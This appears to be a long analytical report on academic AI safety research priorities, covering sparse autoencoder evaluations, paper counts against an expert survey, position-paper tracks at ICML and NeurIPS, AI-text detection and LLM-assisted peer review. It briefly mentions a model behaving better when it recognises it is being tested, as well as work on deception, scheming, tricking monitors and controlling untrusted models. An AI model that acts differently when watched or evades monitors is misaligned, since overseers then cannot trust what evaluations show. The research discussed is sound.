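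SAEs have been most useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, credits them with helping researchers extract a model's hidden goal and discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples and using a simpler method. For instance, Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving better when it recognised that it was being tested. No method, including SAEs, beat one based on the difference between a single pair of prompts.

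The team also explained why its own work in 2024 had gone slowly. It had tried to improve the trade-off between rebuilding accurately and using few features, without knowing what a better score would make possible. In the first six months after the early successes, it learned little about whether SAEs could make models readable. This is good evidence that a score that is easy to improve can misdirect research, but the researchers worked at a company and did not blame conference deadlines. Kantamneni and Engels's team also noted that the usual scores were easy to optimise, and knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. The shortage of published failures may reflect a preference for positive results, or it may mean that few people had run the comparison.

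### Failing early

One could reply to all three cases that most early methods fail in any field, and that finding this out quickly is progress. A failed method can leave behind a useful test, as Smith and colleagues pointed out, and a negative result about today's SAEs does not rule out better ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly says that people with a promising idea for improving SAEs can reasonably continue, provided they do not assume that the current ones work well.

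The reply is strongest for SAEs. Within about a year and a half of the first successes, several groups compared them with simple methods, ICML published one of the negative studies, and a leading team changed its plans. But the comparisons could have come sooner, because linear probes and differences in means were already familiar and took little compute to run. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) now argues for checking research against concrete tasks on current models. The Google DeepMind team writes that it spends about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for such a task.

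Unlearning researchers also found the weaknesses quickly, and some later methods target them directly. The reply is less convincing for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, because many of their developers repeated a mistake that image-classifier researchers had already identified.

A correction can also come too late to prevent harm if people have already acted on the first result. If a company releases a model's weights because it believes unlearning removed dangerous knowledge, it can't withdraw every copy when researchers later recover that knowledge.

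## By 2025: Which safety problems universities publish on

Several groups have counted published safety papers, mostly for other purposes. Their counts help test the claim that academics choose problems they can solve in a few months on current models, but the results depend a good deal on what each group meant by safety.

### Noise first, undesirable behaviour last

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research published up to November 2023. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to deletion. This gave 2,666 papers. To catch influential work outside the databases, they started from 11 well-known papers and followed citations, which added 117. They then dropped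 papers that had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, and 383 remained. These addressed eight kinds of risk, listed here from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect
3. misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system is for or choose the wrong settings
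4. lack of control, including agents whose goals conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, where a learning agent does damage while trying things out
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction or tampering with a reward signal

The few papers on existential risk fell into the last group.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that safety research covers far more than existential risk and continues older engineering practice. Their search words partly produced the ranking, so it would be limited evidence for a critic who used it to argue that academics prefer ordinary machine learning problems with ready-made datasets and scores. One search word, "robust", is a standard term for methods that tolerate noise, and the search had no term for interpretability, deception or oversight. The search also left out LessWrong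 and the Alignment Forum, and therefore missed much of the work on losing control of AI.

### Universities and companies compared

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety or reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis:

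| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers among them | 438 (12%) | 255 (17%) |
| Citations, all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

On average, a company paper received about 3.5 times as many citations as a university paper. Even after allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. In safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. However, researchers often cite a company paper because they use the model or method it describes,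 so citations are a poor guide to how much a paper reduces risk.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss's team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where deployed systems might do harm. Their counts give these shares of all generative AI papers:

| Area | Universities | Companies |
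|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The team calculated that these areas made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The keyword lists were short (the medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician"), so the true shares are probably higher. But only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability.

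### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Research on bias and misinformation is often called AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442. Of those, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

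Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their percentages imply that, of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, about 506 would have stayed within one, so the separation is real. But these numbers are consistent only if each author belongs to one field, and 51% of the authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to the nearer field, and in both cases the figures don't show mixed authors as a separate group.

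They also call the links between safety and ethics research fragile, because 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to analyse 3,555 safety and ethics papers and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field in any depth. This reflects specialisation more than hostility, since labour law is irrelevant to a paper on noisy sensor data, for example, and only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field.

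Topic counts depend more on where the line is drawn between safety and neighbouring fields than on these disputes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a narrower definition of safety, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met it. Silva classified 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

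### What experts would fund

Counts of papers cannot show neglect without some measure of what deserves attention. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to provide one. They listed 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew well. Fifty-three did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. They gave each area two scores from 1 to 5:

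- For importance, they stated how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of economic damage.
- For tractability, they stated how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

O'Brien's team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first (21.25), followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), oversight of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Theories of why deep learning works came near the bottom. Two popular academic subjects also ranked low, with defences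 against jailbreaks and prompt injections in 51st place and robustness to small changes in the input in 65th.

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.8 and it would have come third. The team recruited mainly people whose papers it had used as examples of each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own specialities. The preference for testing dangerous abilities is better supported, because six of the top ten areas involve such testing.

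### Comparing papers with priorities

Silva's count is the newest and most detailed one that can be compared with the survey. A language model classified 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,182 as mainly about safety. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Interpretability accounted for 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%.

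Some of the survey's higher-ranked areas have a close match among Silva's categories:

| Area | Expert rank (of 76) | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons and hacking abilities | 2 and 5 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Deception and scheming | 3 | 14 | 0.6% |
| Safety of interacting agents | 7, 8 and 11 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Controlling models that nobody trusts | 15 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 22 | 3 | 0.1% |

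Together these areas accounted for 50 papers, or 2.3% of the total. Silva counted 127 papers on adversarial robustness alone, a topic close to the area the experts ranked 65th. Interpretability is harder to compare with the experts' ranking because Silva's category covers both the testing and practical use of interpretability methods, which the experts ranked 13th, and the analysis of individual features and circuits, which they ranked 60th.

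The count supports the critics less strongly than it appears to, because several of its features exaggerate the gap. Silva left out datasets and benchmarks tracks, where tests of dangerous abilities are most likely to appear. If 5% of the 460 papers in the 2024 NeurIPS track had tested for dangerous abilities, that would be 23 papers in one year, nearly double the six-year total in the table. Each paper also has only one main category, so a paper that tries to trick a monitoring system might count as red-teaming. Silva did not separate universities from companies either.

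Some of the areas are also new. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, presented its early work on control at ICML only in 2024. Although 85% of the safety papers in the count date from 2024 or 2025, a project takes time to reach a conference.

The survey asked what an additional $10 million would achieve, so experts might give an area a low score because it already has enough people, even if they don't think the existing papers were a mistake. Jailbreak defences could therefore rank low even if the first hundred papers on them were worthwhile.

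Shares can also mislead when a field grows this fast. Universities published 6 papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave, in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Silva writes that the subject almost disappeared because its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the total had grown from 34 papers to 1,282. Theorists had not abandoned the subject, but newcomers chose others, above all attacks on chat models and ways of training them.

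### Five explanations for the gap

Academics may lack access to the systems they would need to study. Tests for dangerous abilities may require a company's strongest model without its safeguards, and studies of real use need conversation logs that companies keep private. One respondent to O'Brien's survey wanted support for academic laboratories to work with the most advanced models. Limited access would also help explain the popularity of interpretability, which researchers can do on small models with public weights. It is not the only reason, because model organisms can be small too and hardly anyone published on them. Strauss and colleagues found that companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to deployment risks than universities did, even though companies hold the logs. They suggest that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise faults in their own products.

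Lack of funding is another possible explanation. Of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle. These are only five opinions, from people who stand to gain from more funding.

Training may also affect which problems researchers choose. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers relied on automatic measurements and only 1.1% used data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers. Doctoral students in machine learning learn to run benchmarks but may never learn to run experiments with people. However, automatic measurements are also quicker, so pressure to publish would produce the same pattern.

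Another possibility is that academics disagree with the survey about which risks matter. The critics disagree with one another too, and each could call the same academic's work marginal for a different reason. Strauss's team complain that ideas about existential risk have drawn companies away from everyday harms. Silva finds that very few conference papers deal directly with catastrophic risks, but is more concerned that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study's definitions class most work on bias as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, think the neglected danger is that chatbots weaken people's skills and become addictive. They found 10 papers on users' thinking and mental health among about 18,000 at leading conferences in 2025.

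Disagreement explains the survey's own ranking less well, because roughly half of the respondents who gave their background were academics. Those academics may be unusual, though, because nine in ten of the people invited did not answer.

The remaining explanation is publication incentives. Chalkidis and Søgaard list "publish or perish" among the reasons some risks get more attention, along with regulation, company interests, how easily people can identify a harm, and industry's influence over academic research. They say the list rests heavily on their own perception. Publication incentives fit red-teaming and robustness, because an author can attack a public model and report a success rate within weeks. They fit interpretability less well, since it is the largest category and has never had an agreed score. They also fit companies less well, because company researchers depend less on conference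 papers for their careers, yet their published work is concentrated on a few topics too.

### How to separate them

Published papers alone cannot show why universities work on some safety problems more than others, because several causes would produce the same papers. ICLR's public rejections would help a little, since someone could use them to compare acceptance rates by topic for papers of similar quality. A lower rate for control research, for example, would suggest that reviewers are part of the cause. Equal rates would not rule out their influence, because researchers who expect a rejection may never start the project.

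A funder with more good applicants than places could get better evidence by running an experiment with two separate lotteries. One would decide who gets access to frontier models and the computing time to use them. The other would decide who may spend three years without having to publish. Everyone would receive the same salary so that differences in pay don't affect the comparison. Before the draws, applicants would rank safety problems by importance and describe their skills.

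If winners of the first lottery moved towards tests of dangerous abilities, a lack of access had been holding them back. If winners of the second moved towards slower problems that they had already ranked high, the pressure to publish had been keeping them from that work. People who carried on as before might already be working on the problems they ranked highest. If they had ranked other problems higher, habit or a lack of skill would be a more likely explanation.

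The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of researchers would normally work on a neglected area and the funder wants to detect a rise to 15%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each side of a comparison needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137 people.

Since everyone takes part in both lotteries, about 275 researchers would be enough if the two effects are additive. Three years may still be too short to remove the incentive, because most participants would need an academic job afterwards and hiring committees would still look at their publications.

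## 2024–2026: Position paper tracks

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Position papers argue for a view about what the field should do. A researcher who thinks universities are neglecting a safety problem can therefore submit that argument to these tracks without a new method or result.

Many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside technical papers, according to ICML's programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *ICML 2024*. The new track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, invited arguments about research priorities, trends in machine learning scholarship, and the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people can.)

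### What reviewers look for

Reviewers in ICML's main track look for original research and novel results. ICML asks position-track reviewers whether the paper makes a compelling case that deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. In the first year, the criteria were a clear position, supporting reasons and evidence, importance, the potential to start a useful discussion, good writing and knowledge of earlier work. By 2026, ICML also required authors to answer at least one credible opposing view and say who should do what to put their proposal into practice. ICML discourages unsupported opinion and wants positions to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable".

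A position paper could argue that conferences should reject safety benchmarks that lack error bars, citing the finding by Bean and colleagues that few language-model benchmark papers include them. It could also explain why a small gap between two models may be chance, answer the objection that repeated runs cost too much for small teams, and propose a new question for the reviewers' form. None of this requires a new experiment, so a main-track reviewer might see no contribution in it.

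Under its 2026 call, NeurIPS judges position papers on novelty, rigour and significance, as it does papers in other tracks, but only the argument has to be new, not the method. This could work against someone who repeats a sound argument that the field has ignored. If a conference has already published a call for error bars and nobody acted on it, a second call might be more useful than a new idea, but reviewers could fairly mark it down as unoriginal.

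### Safety arguments at ICML

ICML's position track is small compared with its main track. These figures come from the conference's fact sheets for ICML (2024), ICML (2025) and ICML (2026):

| Year | Position papers | Main-track papers | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 75 | over 2,600 | 27.5% |
| 2025 | 73 | 3,260 | 27% |
| 2026 | no figure given | 6,552 | 26.6% |

In its 2024 call, ICML expected the two tracks to have similar acceptance rates, but the fact sheets don't give the number of position papers submitted. If the rates were similar, ICML received about 270 position papers in each of the first two years.

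dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a page in a computer science bibliography, lists all 73 position papers from 2025. Seven of the titles mention safety, security, alignment or existential risk. That is 10%, compared with the 6.4% of main-track papers at ten conferences that Silva classified as safety research that year. Titles are a crude guide and seven is a small number, so this is weak evidence that the track favours safety. The track's interest in measurement is clearer, since at least 16 of the titles are about benchmarks, metrics or how to evaluate models.

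Some safety arguments would have been hard to turn into an ordinary machine learning paper. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argued that people could lose control of their economies and governments bit by bit, without any sudden takeover by AI. No benchmark measures this gradual loss of control. David Krueger, a co-author, had urged safety researchers to publish in academic venues.

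Other papers criticised safety research itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argued that certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer, does not yet make a model secure. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued that companies' tests of their own models are not enough and that outsiders need a way to test the models and report flaws.

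ICML (2026) lists the 2026 papers with their abstracts. In one, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński discuss three concepts of "AI alignment" and argue that a measure that promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another, because researchers have different dangers in mind. In another, Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers pay too much attention to the long-term implications of superintelligent AI and should take the lead in arms control for military AI.

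*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Ball and Hackemann, won ICML's 2026 award for the best position paper. It argues that authorities can misuse the methods developers use to give models good values. The runner-up, by Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, criticised research on deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos). They found a gap between the technical problems in the literature and a widespread harm, AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. The track's chairs valued both papers partly for "framing important but neglected issues" (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, 2026).

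The runner-up makes nearly the same complaint about deepfake research that Gilmer's team made about image classifiers in 2018. This is the kind of criticism one hopes for from the track. But most position papers do not win awards, and the ones that do are those the chairs liked best.

### The first year at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the track's first chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), also asked which open problems researchers should work on more and which less. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) report in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that the track received 657 submissions and the organisers desk-rejected 140 of them.

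Many of the rejected papers were what Engelhardt and Gorman called "semi-technical". They typically argued that the community should adopt the authors' own technical method, and offered benchmark scores as evidence. The chairs thought these papers belonged in the main track. Excluding them made sense, because a position track could easily become a second chance for such papers, but it required the chairs to decide where a technical argument ends and a position begins.

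NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 (8%) of the 496 position papers that remained after withdrawals and desk rejections, while the main track accepted 24.5%. The chairs kept the number low so that they could give each author more help with presenting the argument and reaching an audience. They acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores, and authors complained that such a small selection left out too many viewpoints.

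Decisions also came late. NeurIPS (2026) later reported that around 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive. The chairs wanted at least three reviews for every paper. If each paper had three reviewers, and each reviewer had a 35% chance of not responding, only 0.65³, or 27%, of the papers would have received all three reviews. The chairs would have needed emergency reviewers for about 360 of the 496 papers. They eventually advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences before the decisions came out, but some authors still missed those conferences' deadlines.

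The chairs had also replaced the usual rebuttal with a survey of authors and a procedure for reporting misconduct, partly because research suggested that rebuttals can expose reviewers to bullying. The procedure uncovered some misconduct, but authors were frustrated that they could not discuss possible changes with their reviewers.

Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics. The chairs gave two explanations: some of the technical papers belonged in the main track, and the reviewers' range of expertise may have been too narrow.

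For 2026, NeurIPS made its position paper track much more like its other tracks. It recruited reviewers from a shared pool, restored the discussion between authors and reviewers, and set a similar timetable, with papers due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September. It also planned to stop late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own papers in any track. The chairs' new criteria gave more weight to how well authors supported their position and less to how much discussion it might cause. NeurIPS had also given its datasets and benchmarks track separate rules at first, and later brought them closer to the main track's.

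### A detector for AI-written papers

The 2026 call also required people to write position papers themselves, a rule that does not apply in the main track. Authors could use AI for the research, but in the writing only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to declare how they had used it. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced how the chairs had enforced the rule with Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text.

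Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. If the estimate is above 75%, it flags the whole window. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. The chairs compared the track with other venues:

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
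|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and its papers resemble many position papers in style. The 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so they served as a check for false alarms. The FAccT figures cover only accepted papers, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions, which probably include more careless work, so comparing the two NeurIPS tracks is fairer. High scores became much more common in both tracks, but in 2026 they were still over four times as common among position papers.

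Large windows can exaggerate the amount of AI writing. If a person and an AI model wrote a 6,000-word paper in alternating 150-word passages, every 300-word window would be half AI-written, and Pangram might flag all 20. With 100-word windows, a third would be entirely human, a third mixed and a third entirely AI-written, so the score should fall to between 33% and 67%.

The chairs switched to windows of about 100 words for this reason, and the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also tested the shorter windows on ten papers written by ChatGPT. Only seven scored 90% or more, so a cut-off at that level would miss some papers written entirely by AI.

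They then desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, with no normal right of appeal:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspect submissions.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

Another 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS asked for an online copy of each paper with its version history. Authors had to identify a draft from before the main AI edits, one from just after them and the final text, then show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

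With the shorter windows, about 600 papers (62.3% of submissions) scored at least 50%. The chairs acted against only 301 of them, so the enforcement was still lenient in this respect.

### How many rejections were wrong?

The false-positive rate on these submissions is unknown. Audits of Pangram on other texts had found a rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one mistaken flag among the 969 papers. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or more, but that result is also consistent with a true rate as high as 1.9%, which would mean about 18 mistaken flags among the 969.

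Papers from before ChatGPT also don't represent the hardest cases, in which a person wrote the argument and used AI heavily to improve or translate the English. The chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit, translate, rewrite or replace it. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. But zero errors in ten trials is compatible with a true error rate of about 26%. A paper could be rejected only if most of its windows were flagged, so isolated errors would do little harm, but someone who edited a whole paper with the same tool might get the same error in every window.

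There was normally no appeal for the 178 papers, so the chairs also lost the chance to learn how many had complied. Even with a right of appeal, an author whose writing program doesn't save old versions might have trouble proving compliance, although the chairs were willing to consider other evidence.

The chairs accepted that some cases would be borderline, but thought authors should be responsible for settling them. Reviewers can't tell whether the authors checked every line of an AI-written paper or whether the ideas are their own. If the authors didn't check it, reviewers have to. The chairs also saw little benefit in AI-generated text to justify this extra work, because the argument is the whole contribution of a position paper, and such text can be "slick" while departing from what the authors meant.

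This is a good reason to require documentation in future. It is less convincing as a defence of rejection without appeal, because it counts the reviewer time lost to papers wrongly let through but not the harm to papers wrongly rejected. Still, the zeros in the 2022 control make it unlikely that most of the rejections were mistakes. Neither the results of the appeals nor the number of position papers NeurIPS finally accepted for 2026 appears to be public.

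### Fewer places to post an argument

Researchers now have fewer places to share a position paper that a conference has rejected. Machine learning researchers usually post their work on arXiv, a free website that does not require peer review. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept position papers and literature reviews only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

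arXiv blamed a flood of submissions and said that language models had made papers without new results especially "fast and easy to write", in a passage quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. According to 404 Media, arXiv also complained that many of the submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

arXiv now requires position papers to be accepted before they are posted, which makes the conference tracks more important. ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 113 position papers in 2025. A position paper criticising defences against jailbreaks can't go on arXiv if it is rejected, although a team whose new defence is rejected can still post it there the same day. Rando's team released their criticism of research on attacks in 2025, and ICML published it in 2026. A team with a similar position paper now could put it on a personal website or a forum until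 it was accepted, though many academics might not see it there.

### Neglected problems and cheap opinion

Position papers can take little work. Authors don't need to run experiments, and ICML exempts them from its usual requirement to review other papers. Suppose, for illustration, that a position paper takes one month, a paper on a new method takes four, and each is submitted only once. If 25% of both kinds are accepted, a month of work on position papers produces 0.25 acceptances on average, compared with about 0.06 for methods papers. If only 8% of position papers were accepted, as at NeurIPS in 2025, a month of work on them would still produce 0.08 acceptances.

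A low acceptance rate can therefore compensate for papers being easier to write, but it also excludes good arguments, as the NeurIPS chairs found. It did not deter authors, since submissions rose from 657 in 2025 to 969 in 2026. The Pangram scores suggest that many of the new papers took little time to write, though neither AI use nor writing time reliably shows whether a paper's argument is good.

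Some position papers clearly took a lot of work. Sharma, Azarfar and colleagues (2026) simulated a liver transplant committee of AI agents and found that it could disadvantage patients because of their sex, ethnicity or income. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors correct a student who confidently insists on a mistake. Both papers could perhaps have gone to another track, so they are better evidence that position papers can be good than that the track is needed. The argument about gradual disempowerment is a stronger case for the track, because it would have been difficult to publish at ICML in any other form.

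The tracks have given researchers credit for raising neglected problems, but that credit may not lead anyone to work on them, and nobody appears to have measured whether it does. NeurIPS could start with its 2025 submissions by comparing how many papers later appeared on the subjects of the 40 accepted papers with how many appeared on the subjects of the highest-scoring rejected papers.

Two criticisms from 2018 give some reason for doubt. Athalye's team defeated seven of the nine image-classifier defences they tested, one of them only partly, and within two years nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Gilmer's team argued that unnoticeable changes to an image were a poor model of real attacks, yet researchers were still competing on the same small pixel changes in 2024. The comparison is not quite fair, because adding a test is easier than changing research topic. But researchers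 who ignored Athalye's team risked that someone else would publicly break their defence, whereas they could ignore Gilmer's team and still publish.

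## 2025–2026: More submissions, AI-written papers and AI-assisted review

The rise in submissions to the NeurIPS position track was part of a much larger one. Since 2024, submissions have nearly doubled at NeurIPS and more than doubled at ICML and ICLR:

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15,671 | about 9,500 | 7,262 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | about 12,100 | 11,603 |
| 2026 | 30,709 | 24,661 | 19,525 |

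The 2026 NeurIPS figure comes from Arbuzov and colleagues, the ICML figure from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and the ICLR figure from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The earlier NeurIPS and ICLR figures come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The earlier ICML figures are estimates based on the conference's acceptance rate and number of accepted papers.

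Acceptance rates have hardly changed as submissions have grown, so the conferences now publish far more papers. ICML published more than twice as many in 2026 as in 2024. If hiring committees compare candidates by number of papers, a candidate now needs more to stand out.

### More reviewers with less experience

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of listed reviewers grew faster than the number of submissions at both ICLR and NeurIPS. ICLR's list grew from 8,950 to 18,325 reviewers while its submissions rose by 60%, and NeurIPS listed 50% more reviewers for 38% more submissions. Experienced people were harder to find, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. The 199 senior area chairs at NeurIPS in 2025 had about 108 submissions each.

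That year NeurIPS had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of whom had never done the job there. The conference's chairs warned that existing reviewers might not be qualified to judge new topics, which still had few experts. Recent safety topics, such as controlling untrusted models, probably have this problem. The chairs also noticed signs of fatigue. Some reviewers raised a paper's score just to end a discussion with its authors, but stayed silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair.

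Arbuzov's team assume that a proper review takes two hours. At three reviews per paper, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 would take 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. At ICML 2026, main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each.

Resubmission may add more to each reviewer's load than growth in the number of researchers does, because new researchers can also review, while a resubmitted paper adds work without adding reviewers. In a simulation with AI agents as researchers, *Science Utopia?* (2026) found that population growth alone left the load at about two reviews per reviewer. Resubmission alone raised it to 6.64, and the two together raised it to 5.48. As a rough calculation, if each attempt has a 25% chance of success and authors try up to three times, resubmission raises the average number of review rounds per paper from 1 to about 2.3 (1 + 0.75 + 0.5625).

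A reviewer short of time can see in a minute that a method has the best score in a table, but finding out whether a defence would survive an attack designed against it can take days. Growth in submissions could therefore lead reviewers to give more weight to benchmark gains and less to claims that are slow to check. This is plausible, but these counts do not measure it. NeurIPS grew between 2014 and 2021, yet its two committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014. The conference has more than tripled in size since 2021.

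*Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that the volume of submissions leads to rushed decisions, and reports that some senior area chairs publicly objected to rejecting good papers for lack of capacity. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs replied to similar complaints by saying that space had played a negligible role and that the venue could comfortably have held more papers than they accepted.

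### The ICML 2026 experiment

Reviewers can save time by using a language model. ICML banned this in 2025, then tried two policies in 2026. The strict policy still banned all use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the strict policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

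Kim and colleagues used the other 16,877 papers for a randomised experiment. They moved a random tenth to reviewers under the strict policy and left the rest under the permissive one:

| | Strict (1,686 papers) | Permissive (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

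Only the difference in length was clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved that difference. The team also randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were happy with either. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points.

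In an anonymous survey after ICML's decisions, 22.5% of respondents under the strict policy admitted breaking it by using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for ideas for feedback or drafting part of the review. They often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was allowed. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered, and the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught, so the true rates could be higher.

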